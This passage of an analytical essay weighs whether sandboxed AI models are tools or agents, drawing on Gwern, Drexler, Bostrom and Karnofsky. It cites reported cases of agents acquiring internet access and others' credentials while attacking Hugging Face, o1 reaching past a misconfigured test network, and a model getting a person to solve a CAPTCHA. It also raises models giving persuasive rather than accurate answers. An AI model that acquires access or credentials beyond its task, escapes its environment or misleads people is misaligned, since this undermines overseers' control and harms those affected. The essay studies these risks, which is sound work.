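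A closed sandbox and a Scientist AI both have restricted effects, but the Scientist AI is also supposed to limit parts of agency that the sandbox leaves in place, such as the habit of trying again until something works. Researchers often train models for code sandboxes in nearly the opposite way. Feng and colleagues' model, for example, learned through practice to repair its failed programs.

### Why useful tools become more like agents

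Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents, partly because people slow a system down. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, improving the program can at most double the speed. The same applies to debugging. Suppose the model needs 10 seconds to write and run each version, and the manager needs 50 seconds to copy the code and paste back the error. The 21 versions would take 21 minutes. If the tool layer did the copying, they would take three and a half minutes. Doubling the model's speed instead would save less than two minutes.

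Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system more intelligent. He counts as actions many choices that have no direct effect outside the computer, such as which part of an input to examine, how long to keep calculating and which examples to learn from. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that never appeared in those games, and improved from professional to superhuman level.

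A model in a code sandbox can learn from its own attempts because it can run its code and see where each version fails. A model that only reads published programs gets little practice with its own mistakes, since most of those programs are finished.

Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can always match or beat the best tool, because an agent can choose not to act where acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to stop, which is not always true of real models. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the smallest model did worse in most fields with a sandbox than without one.

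The gains from running code support Gwern's argument about intelligence, but the largest gains do not require an internet connection, so they are weaker evidence that models need one. Choosing which file to read also involves much less freedom than acting in the world. Gwern's economic argument is a better reason to connect the sandbox to the internet, because the manager ultimately wants umbrellas in the shop, and a forecast is only a step towards that.

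*Tools want to become agents*, another forum post, argues that a tool might recommend this change itself. If the manager asks for the best plan using the shop's resources, the plan can include the model, since it is one of those resources. The cheapest way to keep umbrellas in stock may be to connect the model to the supplier's ordering system. This could be good advice, so the model could suggest it without a hidden desire for power.

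Bostrom, whom Gwern also quotes, worried that software searching widely enough for a plan might find one that starts with acquiring more computing power or eliminating people who could interrupt it, and then carry that plan out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did acquire internet access and other people's credentials as steps in a task. But OpenAI had set them up as agents from the start, so the incident doesn't show that a tool can become an agent unexpectedly.

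Companies also make agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies build them because users want them, and that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products support the point about demand. The page's example of o1 "breaking out of its test environment" is weaker, because OpenAI had misconfigured the test's network.

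### What carries over to an open sandbox

The model does not change when an administrator turns on network access. If it has learned to divide up a task, read an error and try again, it can use the same skills when a website rejects its request.

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence helps explain this. A released AI system can be a fixed piece of software, so the twenty failed runs need not change the model. They remain in the conversation for the model to use during the rest of that task. Its general debugging skill comes from earlier training, and every copy has it, including copies with internet access. A provider can therefore test a fixed version before releasing it, but a test in a closed sandbox does not show what the model will do with internet access.

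There is some evidence that skills transfer between settings. When Cheng and colleagues trained a small model in a sandbox, its mathematics score also rose in tests without one. In the Hugging Face incident, agents working on practice targets used similar skills against real servers. Neither case measures how much practice in a closed sandbox improves performance on a network. Researchers could measure this by training one copy of a model with a closed sandbox and another with text alone, then testing both on an imitation internet.

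A closed sandbox gives a model no practice with real accounts, slow websites or other people, so some of its skills will not carry over outside it. The model may also learn to retry failed actions without checking whether they took effect, because a failed attempt in the sandbox does almost no harm. For example, a real supplier's website might accept the model's order for 500 umbrellas but time out before confirming it. If the model treats this as a failed run and the same thing happens on 20 more attempts, it will have ordered 10,500 umbrellas.

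*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that planning ability built up in tool-like models will speed up progress when agents arrive. One possible response it gives is to accelerate research on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that less ability accumulates before then. The warning is sound if planning skills transfer well from tools to agents. The proposed response also assumes that agents are unavoidable and that earlier, weaker ones would be safer.

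### Internal organisation or external reach?

People concerned mainly with immediate damage can reasonably call the forecasting model a tool, because its worst likely result is a bad forecast. But anyone who wants to know what it would attempt with more access has to look at how it behaves inside the sandbox.

The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* defines a tool by its internal design, which keeps the search for the best answer separate from the choice of how to present it. A forecasting tool would make the most accurate estimate and then describe it clearly. A system without that separation might give whichever forecast a manager was most likely to accept.

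Drexler argues that developers can optimise advice for its results without optimising it to win acceptance, although he recognises that competition may favour appealing messages. A sandbox cannot enforce this separation. Gwern notes that the people who rate OpenAI's models during training are easily fooled by fluent but wrong answers, so their ratings can reward answers for being persuasive.

Tests inside a sandbox can provide evidence about a model's internal organisation. A researcher could leave out a necessary file and record whether the model asks for it, gives up or looks for a way out. In Anthropic's Siren test, older and newer models behaved very differently even though they had similar opportunities.

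### Does a removable limit count?

The firewall around ChatGPT's 2023 interpreter was part of the product, not the model inside it. The same model could have more agency in another product or under different settings, and providers have since opened several sandboxes to the network. Anyone who claims that a system is "only a tool" therefore has to specify the product, its settings and the date.

A limit built into training, as in Scientist AI, should be harder to remove than a firewall, but it may not be permanent either. A developer could write software that repeatedly queries a non-agentic model for the action that would best achieve a goal and, in Karnofsky's terms, executes that action instead of summarizing it.

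Evidence on this question would include who can remove the limit, how much work removing it would take, and whether users would notice. A limit that takes months of retraining to remove is a better basis for predicting what the system will be next year than a setting that one administrator can change in a minute.

### When a person carries out the advice

A model in a closed sandbox can still affect the world if someone acts on its answer. Gwern points out that Google Maps controls no traffic lights but can change traffic across a city because so many drivers follow its directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated visitors.

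The person may also check the advice, as Karnofsky expected. How much this check limits the model depends on how well the person can judge its work. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mainly chose among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, even a click on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

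Drexler is more optimistic about important decisions. He expects people to keep control of strategy because speed matters less there and they can evaluate the advice. A manager has time to question a plan to close a shop, but may accept a routine stock forecast without looking at it.

Researchers could test how much managers limit the model's influence by putting known errors into forecasts and counting how many managers notice them before placing an order. The fewer who notice, the more the model can affect what the managers control. Even a manager who trusts every forecast is slower than a program, though, and would probably stop before repeating the same order many times.
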